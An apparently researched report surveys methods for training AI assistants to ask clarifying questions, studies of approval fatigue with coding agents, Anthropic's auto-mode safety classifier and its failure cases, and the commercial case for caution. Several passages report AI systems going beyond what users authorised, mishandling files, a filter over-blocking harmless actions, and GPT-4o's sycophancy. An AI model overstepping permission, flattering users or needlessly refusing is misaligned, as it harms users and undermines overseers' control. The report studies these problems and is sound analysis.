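Here h is the conversation so far and z is a piece of information the assistant could ask for, such as an arrival deadline. Q is the expected result if the assistant asks for z now, and V is the expected result if it proceeds in its own way, which may include asking something later. The difference g is the value of asking for z now.

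The system estimates a question's value by running the same task several times from the same point, with the same hidden user goal. Suppose the assistant proceeds without asking in two runs, which score 0.4 and 0.6, and first asks about the deadline in two others, which score 0.7 and 0.9. The question's estimated value is the difference between the average scores, 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If a run that asks about the user's favourite airline scores 0.5, that question's estimated value is zero.

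CLEAT measures what a particular assistant does with the answer, whereas the value of information in earlier sections assumes that the assistant makes the best use of it. In the paper's example, two assistants predict a coin toss, and both always guess the same side if they aren't told the result. When the user tells them, one uses the result and gains half a point on average, while the other ignores it and gains nothing. The answer contains the same information for both, but the question is worth asking only for the first.

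The value of a question therefore changes during training, rising as the assistant gets better at using answers and falling as it gets better at managing alone. CLEAT trains the assistant together with a small network, called the controller, that predicts the value of each possible question. New runs keep the controller's predictions up to date. When the researchers stopped updating the controller during training, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 percentage points across six tests.

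The individual estimates are very noisy. If each run is equally likely to succeed or fail, the difference in success rate between two pairs of runs has a standard deviation of 0.5, which is larger than the benefit of most questions. The controller therefore has to average over many conversations. The method also needs to replay a conversation from the same point with the same user, which is easy in a simulation but nearly impossible with a real person.

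The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model and tested it on four benchmarks, including IN3, which mixes vague and complete instructions. On IN3, the trained assistant asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions. Across both kinds, it correctly decided whether to ask 83.95% of the time, compared with 65.7% for the untrained model, 77.5% for one trained to imitate good examples, and 70.1% for an untrained model more than three times as large.

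These figures also imply that it asked needless questions about more than 16% of the complete instructions. Its overall accuracy is slightly lower than its accuracy on vague instructions, so its accuracy on complete ones must be lower still. On another benchmark, AskMind, it uncovered every missing point in only 34.9% of tasks, although that was the best result of any method tested.

Huang and colleagues also compared the two kinds of reward directly. During training, CLEAT uses its predictions to choose which questions to try. When the researchers based this choice on information instead of value, results were worse in all six tests, and in two of them they were worse than with no guidance. The researchers suggest that informative questions may have used up turns the assistant needed for the task.

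A version of *CollabLLM* trained on the same model scored 67.9% on judging when to ask, only slightly better than the untrained model. This is weak evidence against *CollabLLM*, because that version was trained on a fixed set of simulated conversations.

CLEAT asks a question whenever the predicted value of asking is above zero. It subtracts a penalty for the user's time only if the benchmark sets one, so without a penalty it will ask even when the predicted improvement is very small.

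### Separating kinds of uncertainty without retraining

Many companies build on models they can't retrain. They can still ask the model to report how unsure it is, but a single confidence score mixes two kinds of uncertainty. An assistant that is unsure because a shop sells forty similar shirts should keep looking, while one that is unsure because the user never mentioned a size should ask.

In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has the model report two numbers at every step: its confidence in its next action and its uncertainty about the request. An uncertainty of 0 means that the request fully specifies the task, 0.5 that it leaves open something the user probably cares about, and 1 that critical details are missing. The model must ask for clarification if its uncertainty is 0.5 or higher.

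Matsnev tested five models on shopping and household tasks after removing details from half the requests, and scored them with F1, which combines the share of vague requests the model asked about with the share of its questions that concerned vague requests. Reporting two numbers instead of one raised the models' average F1 from about 0.18 to 0.46 on the shopping tasks and from 0.39 to 0.68 on the household tasks.

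The improvement is large, but the final scores aren't impressive. When half the requests are vague, an assistant that asks about every request, clear or vague, has an F1 of 0.67. The new method averaged well below that on shopping tasks and barely above it on household tasks. Results also varied greatly between models. On the shopping tasks, GLM-4.7 asked for clarification on 83% of the vague requests and GPT-5.1 on 11%.

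The extra instructions may also distract the model. Average task success across all models and benchmarks fell from 28.6% to 27.0%. A drop of this size could be chance, but GPT-5.1's success on one set of realistic websites fell from 32.1% to 19.2%. Matsnev found cases where the model used most of its reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on the action.

When an assistant is missing information, it may be able to look it up instead of asking the user. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, classified 19,022 steps in customer service tasks. In 89.1% of them, the missing information was something the assistant could look up, such as a booking's status or a company policy. In the other 10.9%, it was what the user wanted. An assistant that asked a question whenever it was unsure would mostly be asking people for facts it could already access.

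Their system, PROUR, works out where the missing information is. At each step it generates five interpretations of what the user wants. For each interpretation k, it estimates the probabilities p_k of the possible next actions, and then it calculates two quantities:

doubt about the user = H(p̄) − average of H(p_k)

doubt about the world = average of H(p_k)

H is entropy, which is 0 when one action is certain and about 0.69 when two are equally likely, and p̄ is the average of the five sets of probabilities. If the interpretations lead to different actions, the doubt about the user is high. If the assistant would be unsure what to do even after settling on an interpretation, the doubt about the world is high.

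Suppose a customer asks to move to "a later flight", which could mean later that day or the next day. With those two interpretations, the sums look like this:

| Situation | If "later" means that day | If "later" means the next day | Doubt about the user | Doubt about the world | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The meaning decides the flight | Book the 18:00 | Book the 09:00 | 0.69 | 0 | Ask the customer |
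| The ticket's rules are unknown | Change or rebook, 50% each | Change or rebook, 50% each | 0 | 0.69 | Look up the rules |
| Both meanings need the same step | Open the booking | Open the booking | 0 | 0 | Open the booking |

If both quantities are high, PROUR asks the customer before it looks anything up, because what it should look up may depend on the answer. Its lookups can only read information, so a mistaken one does no damage.

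With a small model as the agent, PROUR raised the success rate from 17.4% to 28.2% and reduced steps per task from 28.9 to 21.3. It asked the customer 2.2 questions and made 4.8 lookups per task. A version that could only ask reached 25.2%, and one that could only look things up reached 22.9%. Simply telling a model to choose between acting, asking and looking up gave 25.8%, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on the entropy calculation.

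PROUR leaves the agent unchanged but uses a small trained model to write the questions. A larger model without that training worked equally well, at 28.8%. A company could therefore use the system without training anything, though it would have to pay for several extra model calls at each step.

### Putting the behaviour into written rules

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which Anthropic uses in training. A written rule can express distinctions that a numerical reward leaves out, but it affects behaviour only if the training and tests reflect its intended meaning.

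*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked how well models followed their developers' rules. For each rule, the researchers generated test prompts, collected the model's responses, and had a model from the same company judge them. Anthropic's models complied 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. The models and rules date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products.

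It is hard to specify the right amount of caution in a written rule. One of OpenAI's rules, for example, told the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm without "overstepping", and to give a disclaimer and generic advice. Most models scored badly on it. In one test, they explained how to perform CPR, which served the rule's purpose, but the judges marked this as a violation because it went beyond generic advice.

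A rule about asking questions could fail in the same way. Almost every request is ambiguous in some respect, so if the rule is to ask when a request is ambiguous, a strict judge could penalise an assistant that sensibly picked a reversible option instead. The judge in this kind of audit also sees only one response, so it can check whether the assistant asked but not whether the user's answer was useful. Human raters in ordinary RLHF have the same limitation.

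### Uncertainty or a habit of asking?

An assistant could ask at the right moments without being uncertain about the user's preferences. It might only have learned that requests with certain features call for a question. *Assistance with large language models* acknowledges that its training method could teach a model any pattern of interaction, including ones unrelated to working out what the user wants.

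Of the methods above, PROUR comes closest to an explicit belief, since it lists possible goals and works out what each implies. But it gives them equal weight, so a goal counts for more only if the model happens to generate it more than once. CIGAsk has no explicit belief, and its reward for asking depends on a label. CLEAT's controller predicts the value of a question from the conversation, without listing what the user might want.

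A network can develop a belief internally even if its design includes no explicit one, as the small model studied by Tsvilodub and colleagues did. Nobody seems to have looked for such a belief in models trained to ask.

A behavioural test could keep the user's words the same and change something else that should affect the decision:

| Change | Assistant that acts on a belief | Assistant with a habit tied to the wording |
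|---|---|---|
| A wrong ticket becomes cheap to fix | Asks less often | Asks as before |
| The record shows the user always flies direct | Books the direct flight | Asks as before |
| Only one flight is left | Stops asking which flight the user wants | Asks as before |
| The reply may come from someone else | Confirms it or places a hold | Follows the reply |

The first change is the most informative, because the theory predicts where the behaviour should switch. In the earlier ticket example, with a penalty of 1 point for asking, an assistant that is 95% sure should ask if a wrong ticket would lose the user 20 points and book if it would lose them 2. Training with CIGAsk's signed reward gives an assistant no incentive to learn this difference, because the reward is the same however much a mistake would harm the user.

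None of these studies ran such a test, and their evidence is ambiguous. The CIGAsk model asked for clarification on only 5.6% and 9.4% of requests in two sets of general knowledge questions it hadn't trained on, so it doesn't ask indiscriminately. When someone in one of these sets wanted to know who had won an Oscar "this month", it asked "Which year are you asking about?" That is a reasonable question, but it is also the one the model had learned to ask from training on financial tables.

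CLEAT offers a small sign that training can teach more than a habit of asking. When asked for a program that averages the numbers in a file, without being told which column to use, the untrained model picked the first column. The trained model wrote a program that lets the user choose the column, which works whatever they had in mind. A habit of asking wouldn't produce that response, although this is a single example that the researchers selected. The trained model also did better than the untrained one on two kinds of task it hadn't trained on.

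On this evidence, the training has produced assistants that recognise many incomplete requests and, in CLEAT's case, take some account of whether an answer would help them. There isn't yet good evidence that they use a belief about what the user wants to decide when to ask, what to choose and how to treat a correction. A habit of asking for missing details may be enough for booking flights. But the argument that an uncertain AI will accept being switched off depends on the AI treating a person's objection as evidence about what that person wants. An assistant that has only learned to ask about missing dates doesn't have that reason to stop.

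Researchers could test for a belief more directly by finding the activity inside the network that represents a preference for direct flights and strengthening it. If the assistant has a belief, it should then book the direct flight and stop asking about layovers. If only the booking changes, something other than a belief is causing the questions.

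## How much caution do users tolerate?

Even well-chosen questions help only if users read and answer them. People accept a few such questions, and in experiments they are slightly more satisfied with assistants that ask them. Frequent requests for approval work much worse. Users of coding agents approve almost all of these requests, and in the largest test so far, reviewers let through 86% of the dangerous commands they saw.

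### What caution costs the user

Earlier sections used a single number, c, for the burden of a question. That number combines several kinds of burden, and reducing one can increase another.

The time it takes to answer an assistant's questions is often the smallest burden they place on users. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 90 people answered two multiple-choice questions before each recommendation from an assistant. Asked whether this took extra effort, they gave an average rating of 2.8 out of 7.

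Interrupting users can matter more. *EgoAsk* (2026) tested a system that learns where a person's belongings go by asking questions, so that a household robot can tidy up. One participant had already moved on to other objects while the system was still asking about the first. Two others enjoyed the questions, and one of them found it pleasant to chat while working.

Stopping to ask can also delay the task, because nobody may be there to answer. If the agent asks a ten-second question two minutes after the user has left for an hour, the task waits 58 minutes. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. One said a task might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Ten often stayed to watch for mistakes, which tended to feel like wasted time. Those who switched to something else had to keep checking whether the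 agent had finished or needed input.

The last drawback of caution is that an assistant may refuse, or do only part of the job, when the user wanted action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a rare measurement of this. The company built a filter to block risky actions by its coding agent, Claude Code, and tested it on 10,000 real actions from its employees. A first version, told to block when in doubt, stopped 8.5% of the harmless actions. Adding a second check of everything the first had flagged reduced this to 0.4%, but also let more dangerous actions through.

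### How people supervise a coding agent

The most detailed evidence about everyday use comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, some in Claude Code and some through the public interface that other companies use to build agents. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings.

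Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. A turn is the work Claude does between a user's message and the next time it stops. More experienced users interrupted Claude in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the company lists other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and some of the rise in automatic approval may simply come from people changing a default they never liked. People who found the tool frustrating also probably stopped using it before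 their 750th session.

Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. This suggests that it asks partly in response to its own uncertainty. But Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect how often it asks.

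Claude's reasons for stopping also show that "asking" covers several activities. Claude stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, and to get test results or other diagnostic information in 21%. Only 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request, and 11% were to get approval. Users interrupted Claude most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). So users were often supplying information that Claude might have obtained earlier by asking a good question.

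The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

Anthropic examined about a million individual actions on the public interface. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% seemed to involve a human in some way (87% on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones).

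Claude made these estimates, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the data themselves. When they checked the method, Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so true involvement is probably lower. Some of the actions may have been tests with no real consequences. The data also comes from one company and is mostly about software, where a user can run the result to see if it works. People might hand over control less readily in law or medicine, where checking an agent's work can take as much expertise as doing it.

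### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve one action after another stop paying close attention to them, a problem developers call approval fatigue. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research on permission prompts, in which people paid less and less attention to repeated warnings.

The approval rates for Claude Code are consistent with this. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests to carry out an action but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. The 97% alone is weak evidence, since most of the actions are routine and a careful reviewer would approve them too. A better test is how people respond to clearly dangerous requests.

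Anthropic ran such a test through a research vendor, with 1,053 paid professional testers working on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. At one point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more earlier requests.

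The fall from 17% to 5% is good evidence of fatigue, but fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have picked up the habit of approving commands in other work, or not understood what the commands would do. Having no project of their own to lose may also have made them careless, although they knew someone was evaluating them. The company published the results to support a change to its product, so an independent replication would be valuable.

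Code review shows a slower version of the same change. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared people's early and late reviews of code that AI agents submitted to public software projects. Approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while reviewers put less effort into comments. The submissions did not get smaller, and approval of human-written code fell over the same period. Submissions also waited longer for review, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign that growing workloads had made approval a reflex. The other changes might also have come from reviewers learning to trust good agents.

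Approval requests are also hard to judge when they describe a command without its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review were a factor in 105. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, in some cases to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request hadn't made clear what would happen. For example, a request to run a script may show the script's name but not the changes it will make.

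Approval fatigue weakens the argument that an uncertain AI should defer to people, because that argument depends on their decisions being informative. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that a command is safe, and its user approves every safe command and, like the testers, 86% of dangerous ones. By Bayes' rule, the user's approval raises that probability only to 91%.

Approvals are also poor evidence of what users prefer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes systems that make fewer requests by reusing earlier decisions or predicting future ones. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may keep approving because they are tired or under pressure to deliver. A system that treats each approval as a considered choice would learn that its user wants whatever it proposes.

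### Replacing requests with automatic checks

In response, Anthropic stopped asking users about most actions. In August 2026 it began making "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

Claude Code's auto mode applies more scrutiny to actions that could do more harm. Claude can read and search files freely. It can edit files inside the user's project without a check, because version control lets the user review and undo the edits. A separate AI classifier checks most other actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

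In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, since people may use the two modes for different work.

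In an earlier test, Anthropic's engineers ran the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to go beyond what a user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses they examined, it had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, for instance, hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The classifier, like the assistant, therefore has to work out what a vague request permits.

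Anthropic acknowledged that the earlier version was arguably a step backwards for someone who reviewed every action carefully. The company still recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

### Showing users what the agent decided

Another option is to let the agent finish without interruption and then show the user which choices it made for them. Two experiments from late 2026 tested versions of this idea.

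In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people who knew some statistics to judge two questions from data, one about whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs and the other about fights between capuchin monkeys. Experts had produced nine defensible analyses of each question, with results ranging from positive to negative. Participants saw a single analysis for one question and either three or all nine for the other. The researchers told participants that the analyses came from an AI.

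Participants stated their belief before and after, which gave a measure of how far they followed the result:

weight of advice = (final belief − first belief) / (displayed result − first belief)

Someone who first guesses 10, sees a result of 20 and settles on 15 has given that result a weight of 0.5. Showing people several analyses lowered the weight they gave to an extreme result by about 0.28. Their final beliefs were also closer to the middle of the nine results.

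People spent about 138 seconds longer on the display with several analyses and rated both the task and the presentation as more demanding, but two-thirds still preferred it. Going from three analyses to nine added little, so a short list of alternatives may be enough. Participants seldom thought of alternatives themselves; when asked what they would try next, only six named a specific change to the analysis.

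The size of the benefit depends on the design, because the single analysis was always the one with the highest or lowest result. An agent that happened to choose a typical analysis would mislead people less, but a user who sees only one result can't tell whether it is typical.

Pu and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, showed people an agent's choices while it was still working. Their system, Sidecar, is a panel next to the main chat. It lists decisions the agent has made that the user never specified, such as a formula for how many dishes a party needs, and suggests other directions to explore. Sidecar can't change the work itself. Sixteen employees of a large technology company made short videos or small web applications, once with Sidecar and once without, then rated the experience from 1 to 7:

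| Median rating | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Made progress while the agent worked | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Considered alternatives they wouldn't have thought of | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Attention felt fragmented | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Participants spent 13% of their waiting time in other browser tabs with Sidecar and 35% without it. Six of them spotted an unwanted decision while the agent was still working, and one realised the agent was building the wrong game while there was still time to intervene. This suggests that people accepted less of what the agent chose, but unlike the Washington experiment, the study didn't measure that directly. The study also covered only a single session of assigned tasks, and five participants said novelty had made them more engaged.

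The extra effort came partly from which decisions Sidecar showed. It showed a designer with no coding background questions about an algorithm that she had been happy to leave to the agent, but she wanted to know why the agent had picked a certain font. Another participant was comfortable thinking one step ahead, but each new suggestion arrived before they had dealt with the last. An assistant therefore has to be selective about what it shows, even when it doesn't require an answer.

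### Do people like being asked?

People do seem to like good questions. Zheng and colleagues had 90 participants who answered questions and another 90 who received recommendations without being asked any. Each participant made three everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock or planning a trip, and each scenario listed some firm requirements. One of the three recommendations met every requirement, and the other two each broke one.

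| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Average time reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted correct recommendations unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted faulty recommendations unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The questions made people more satisfied and more willing to accept recommendations, but no better at telling whether a recommendation was right. Acceptance rose by about as much for faulty recommendations as for correct ones.

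People accepted 60% of recommendations with a mistake on a topic the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere. In the smart-lock scenario, for example, the assistant might ask whether users want to install the lock themselves, then recommend one that suits their answer but takes two weeks to arrive when they need it within one. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people regard a topic as settled once they have discussed it. The recommendations also matched people's answers, which may have made them more appealing, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

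The participants had no stake in these decisions and might have read more carefully if they had been spending their own money. Still, the theory of cautious assistants relies on people both to answer questions and to catch mistakes, and this result suggests that asking users a question may make them worse at catching mistakes.

All the questions in this experiment had passed a quality check. Bad questions can be worse than none. In web search research that Zheng and colleagues cite, good clarifying questions improved people's search performance and poor ones made it worse. *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024) notes that badly worded questions frustrate and confuse people. It finds that specific questions work better than generic ones, and that short, ambiguous searches benefit most from clarification.

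*Curiosity by Design* (2025) trained a coding assistant to ask clarifying questions and had users compare its questions with those of an ordinary model. Users judged the trained model's questions more precise and focused in 68% of cases, but a better fit for the context in only 45%. Both models asked questions, so the study doesn't show whether users would have preferred none.

### Asking less without guessing more

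The simplest remedy is to limit how many questions an assistant may ask during a task. A developer can set this question budget without estimating how much each question bothers the user, and it gives the assistant a reason to save its questions for what matters most. But a fixed budget is the same for every request. A limit of two questions would have been far too strict in the database experiment described earlier, where the agent did much better with ten.

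A budget can instead grow with the time the agent spends on a task. Sidecar, for example, offers more suggestions during a three-minute job than during a thirty-second one. None of these studies tested budgets of different sizes on real users, so there is no good evidence for any particular size.

Asking questions in batches interrupts the user less often without reducing the number of questions. Suppose a user needs ten seconds to answer a question and a minute to get back into their own work after each interruption. Four separate questions take 280 seconds of the user's time, while four asked together take 100. It is usually best to ask the batch before the work starts, because an answer can lose much of its value once the agent has built on a wrong guess. However, some questions arise only later, and some depend on earlier answers.

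People also differ in when they want to be asked. In *EgoAsk*, some participants preferred to answer questions after they had finished tidying, though one expected that remembering would take effort. Another suggested that the system ask immediately only about objects that don't have a fixed place. A third wanted a way to pause the questions when busy. Asking at the end works for a robot that is learning for next time, but it is too late for an agent that needs the answer to do the current job.

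An assistant can avoid waiting by stating an assumption that the user can correct. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe a teacher who asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children and six adults. The agent assumes that all the children live in the state, the teacher approves the purchase, and the school pays a surcharge at the door. If the agent had stated its assumption next to the price, the teacher could have corrected it. Showing the non-resident price too would have been even better, because the teacher may not know that residence affects the price.

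The statement has to be specific to be useful. A participant in *EgoAsk* complained that the system said "Okay, I've remembered it" without saying what it had remembered. Zheng and colleagues add that marking a whole topic as "covered" could make people even less likely to check it. They suggest that the assistant show which requirements it has checked, and check its own work most carefully on topics it has asked about.

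Stated assumptions work only if the user sees them before the agent does something permanent, such as buying the tickets. This is the main reason to scale caution to what the user can undo. If 0.8% of an agent's actions are irreversible, an agent that asks for approval only before those would ask about four times in 500 actions, instead of 500 times if it asked before every action. The share varies widely between jobs, since an agent that emails customers takes irreversible actions all day. Some actions that look easy to reverse can also cause lasting harm. A user can delete a file that an agent published by mistake, but people may already have read it.

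For the requests that remain, *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that developers show users whether they could recover from the action. Asking about larger decisions may also help, since users reject plans 13 times as often as individual actions, though some of those rejections are probably changes of mind.

Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require human approval for every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily making them safer. Anthropic benefits commercially from this position, but the evidence on approval fatigue supports it. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his own coding, often in three or four sessions at once, but checks each action himself when Claude reviews another team's code for him.

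## Does caution give a company a commercial advantage?

Caution might give a company a commercial advantage, but nobody has shown that it does, and no published study appears to isolate the commercial effect of an assistant's uncertainty about what its users want. Caution saves customers time when mistakes are serious, but the company profits only if customers notice the mistakes it prevents, and they usually can't. The best-known agents that act unprompted ask before they spend money, but mostly because of fixed rules about sensitive actions, so their popularity is weak evidence that uncertainty about users' preferences attracts customers.

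### Russell's argument

In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell imagines a household robot that cooks the family cat for dinner because it doesn't know that the cat's sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value. He writes that one such mistake would put the whole domestic robot industry out of business, including companies whose robots would never do this. He concludes that there are "very strong, near-term economic incentives" for robots to understand human values, and adds that an assistant that adapts quickly to its owner has obvious benefits.

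In the slides for his talk *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell uses the imagined headline "Deranged robot cooks kitty for family dinner" to make the point that even "subintelligent" systems need to know what people value. A robot doesn't have to be more intelligent than its owners to do this kind of damage. *Human Compatible* adds a more positive reason to buy a cautious machine. Because it can ask questions, seek permission and do trial runs, it has more useful ways to behave than a machine with a fixed objective.

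Caution favours a particular company only if mistakes about users' preferences are serious, buyers know which products make them, and caution prevents them. A household robot that cooks the family cat easily meets all three conditions, because the mistake is terrible, everyone would hear about it, and one question would have prevented it. Most mistakes an assistant makes are more like booking a hotel on the wrong side of town, which meets the conditions less clearly.

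### When questions save time

Suppose a cautious assistant asks 150 questions over 1,000 tasks. Each question takes the customer a minute to answer, and together the questions prevent five errors.

time saved = errors prevented × minutes per error − questions × minutes per question

An assistant whose caution prevents five errors but takes up 150 minutes of its customers' time breaks even if each error would have wasted 30 minutes. If each would have wasted 60 minutes, the assistant saves 300 minutes, for a net gain of two and a half hours. At 20 minutes per error it saves only 100, and its customers would have been better off with the mistakes.

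Small changes to the questions matter a lot:

| Assistant | Time saved if an error costs 20 minutes | Time saved if an error costs 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 150 questions, 5 errors prevented | −50 minutes | +150 minutes |
| The same, plus a minute to refocus after each question | −200 minutes | 0 |
| 30 better-chosen questions, 4 errors prevented | +50 minutes | +210 minutes |

The assistant in the last row lets one more error through than the others but still does better in both columns. A company that wants to profit from caution therefore has more to gain from an assistant that chooses its questions well, which current models do poorly, than from one that asks more of them.

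The number of errors prevented is also the easiest figure to overestimate. Suppose the 150 questions are requests for approval that give customers a chance to stop ten errors, and customers stop five. If they were instead as inattentive as the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment, who refused about 14% of dangerous commands, they would stop about 1.4. The assistant would then waste more than an hour of their time, even if each prevented error saved them 60 minutes. A company can sometimes improve safety while asking customers fewer questions, as with the automatic check in that experiment.

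An average also doesn't show how unevenly customers are affected. A cautious assistant asks every customer questions to prevent errors that would affect only a few. Someone worried about a ruined holiday may reasonably prefer that assistant even if it takes a little more time on average, much as people buy insurance that costs more than it is likely to pay out.

### Who pays, and who notices

An assistant's questions take up the customer's time. Its errors can affect several people. The customer has to sort out a wrong booking, a shop may have to handle a return, and a colleague may read an email that nobody meant to send. The company that made the assistant loses money only through refunds, support calls, wasted computing and lost customers.

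How a company charges affects whether caution gives it a commercial advantage. With a flat subscription, redoing a task uses computing power that the company pays for and brings in no extra revenue. If customers pay for each task, the company earns money from both attempts. A subscription with a usage limit falls in between, because the second attempt also uses up some of the customer's allowance.

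Lost customers are probably the larger item, and they depend on what customers notice. Suppose 20 subscribers share the 1,000 tasks, 50 each per month. The questions annoy 3% of the subscribers so much that they cancel, an average loss of 0.6 subscribers. Without the questions, five subscribers would each suffer an error, and 20% of those who blamed the assistant would cancel. Caution then pays for the company if

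5 × share who blame the assistant × 0.2 > 0.6

so at least 60% of the affected customers have to blame the assistant. If all of them do, caution saves the company 0.4 subscribers a month. If only half do, it loses 0.1, although at 60 minutes per error the customers still gain two and a half hours between them. The percentages are invented, but they show how the same assistant can be good for its users and bad for the company that sells it.

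The share would probably often be low. When an assistant makes a mistake because a customer's request left something out, the customer may blame themselves or the airline. Customers also don't see the errors that caution prevents. If an assistant asks "Do you need a checked bag?", the customer notices the question but can't tell whether the assistant would otherwise have bought a fare without one.

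Trying both products doesn't help much either. Suppose the careless assistant makes ten errors per 1,000 tasks and the cautious one makes five. In a month of 50 tasks, 61% of the careless assistant's customers would see no error at all, compared with 78% of the cautious one's. Meanwhile, if the 150 questions fall on different tasks, about four in five customers would meet one in their first ten tasks. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of tasks needed to detect a difference d between two error rates with an average of p:

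tasks per assistant ≈ 16 p(1 − p) / d²

With p = 0.0075 and d = 0.005, that is about 4,800 tasks, or eight years of use with each assistant. A company with millions of users could collect that much evidence in an hour, and a large employer or independent tester could do it in a trial. An individual choosing between two apps can't collect that much and has to rely on reputation, which tends to reflect the rare mistakes that make the news.

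### What customers and ratings reward

Some buyers see caution as a defect. OpenAI's Operator, an early-2025 agent that used a web browser for its user, had to ask for confirmation before submitting an order or sending an email. Futurism complained that this undermined the idea of an agent that acts for you, because the user still had to stay and check its work. Experienced users of coding agents turn on automatic approval more often than beginners do, and participants in the Minecraft study preferred the AI that built more of their house.

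OpenAI nevertheless kept the confirmations. Its next agent, described in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), also asked permission before consequential actions. OpenAI can see how its customers behave and has kept the confirmations through several products, which is some evidence that they aren't commercially fatal. However, the company may keep them for legal reasons and not because customers like them.

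A company that follows its customers' ratings closely can also end up with an assistant that pleases them but serves them badly. OpenAI learned this in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic, flattering people, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training. Combined with other changes, this weakened the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check, although it had seemed sensible on its own because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers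 had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

The episode supports the sceptics on one point, because the short-term measures favoured the worse product. A clarifying question has the same disadvantage as an honest disagreement, because the user feels the annoyance now and the benefit later, if at all. But embarrassment can evidently change a product fast, since OpenAI withdrew the update within days of a public outcry and afterwards said it would treat problems of this kind as a reason to block a launch. Any lasting commercial damage is harder to see, as OpenAI reported about 500 million weekly ChatGPT users at the end of March 2025 and about 700 million in August.

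None of this tested preference uncertainty directly. A sycophantic assistant could be very unsure what its user wants and agree with whatever they say.

### Dots and Muse

Since September 2026, two large companies have been selling agents that act without waiting for a command. Meta launched Muse on 8 September. It makes suggestions unprompted, keeps working after the user closes the app, and can send email, book travel and buy things. OpenAI followed three weeks later with Dots, which it describes in *Introducing dots* as "always-on agents built to handle everything". Dots can also text their owners with news, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

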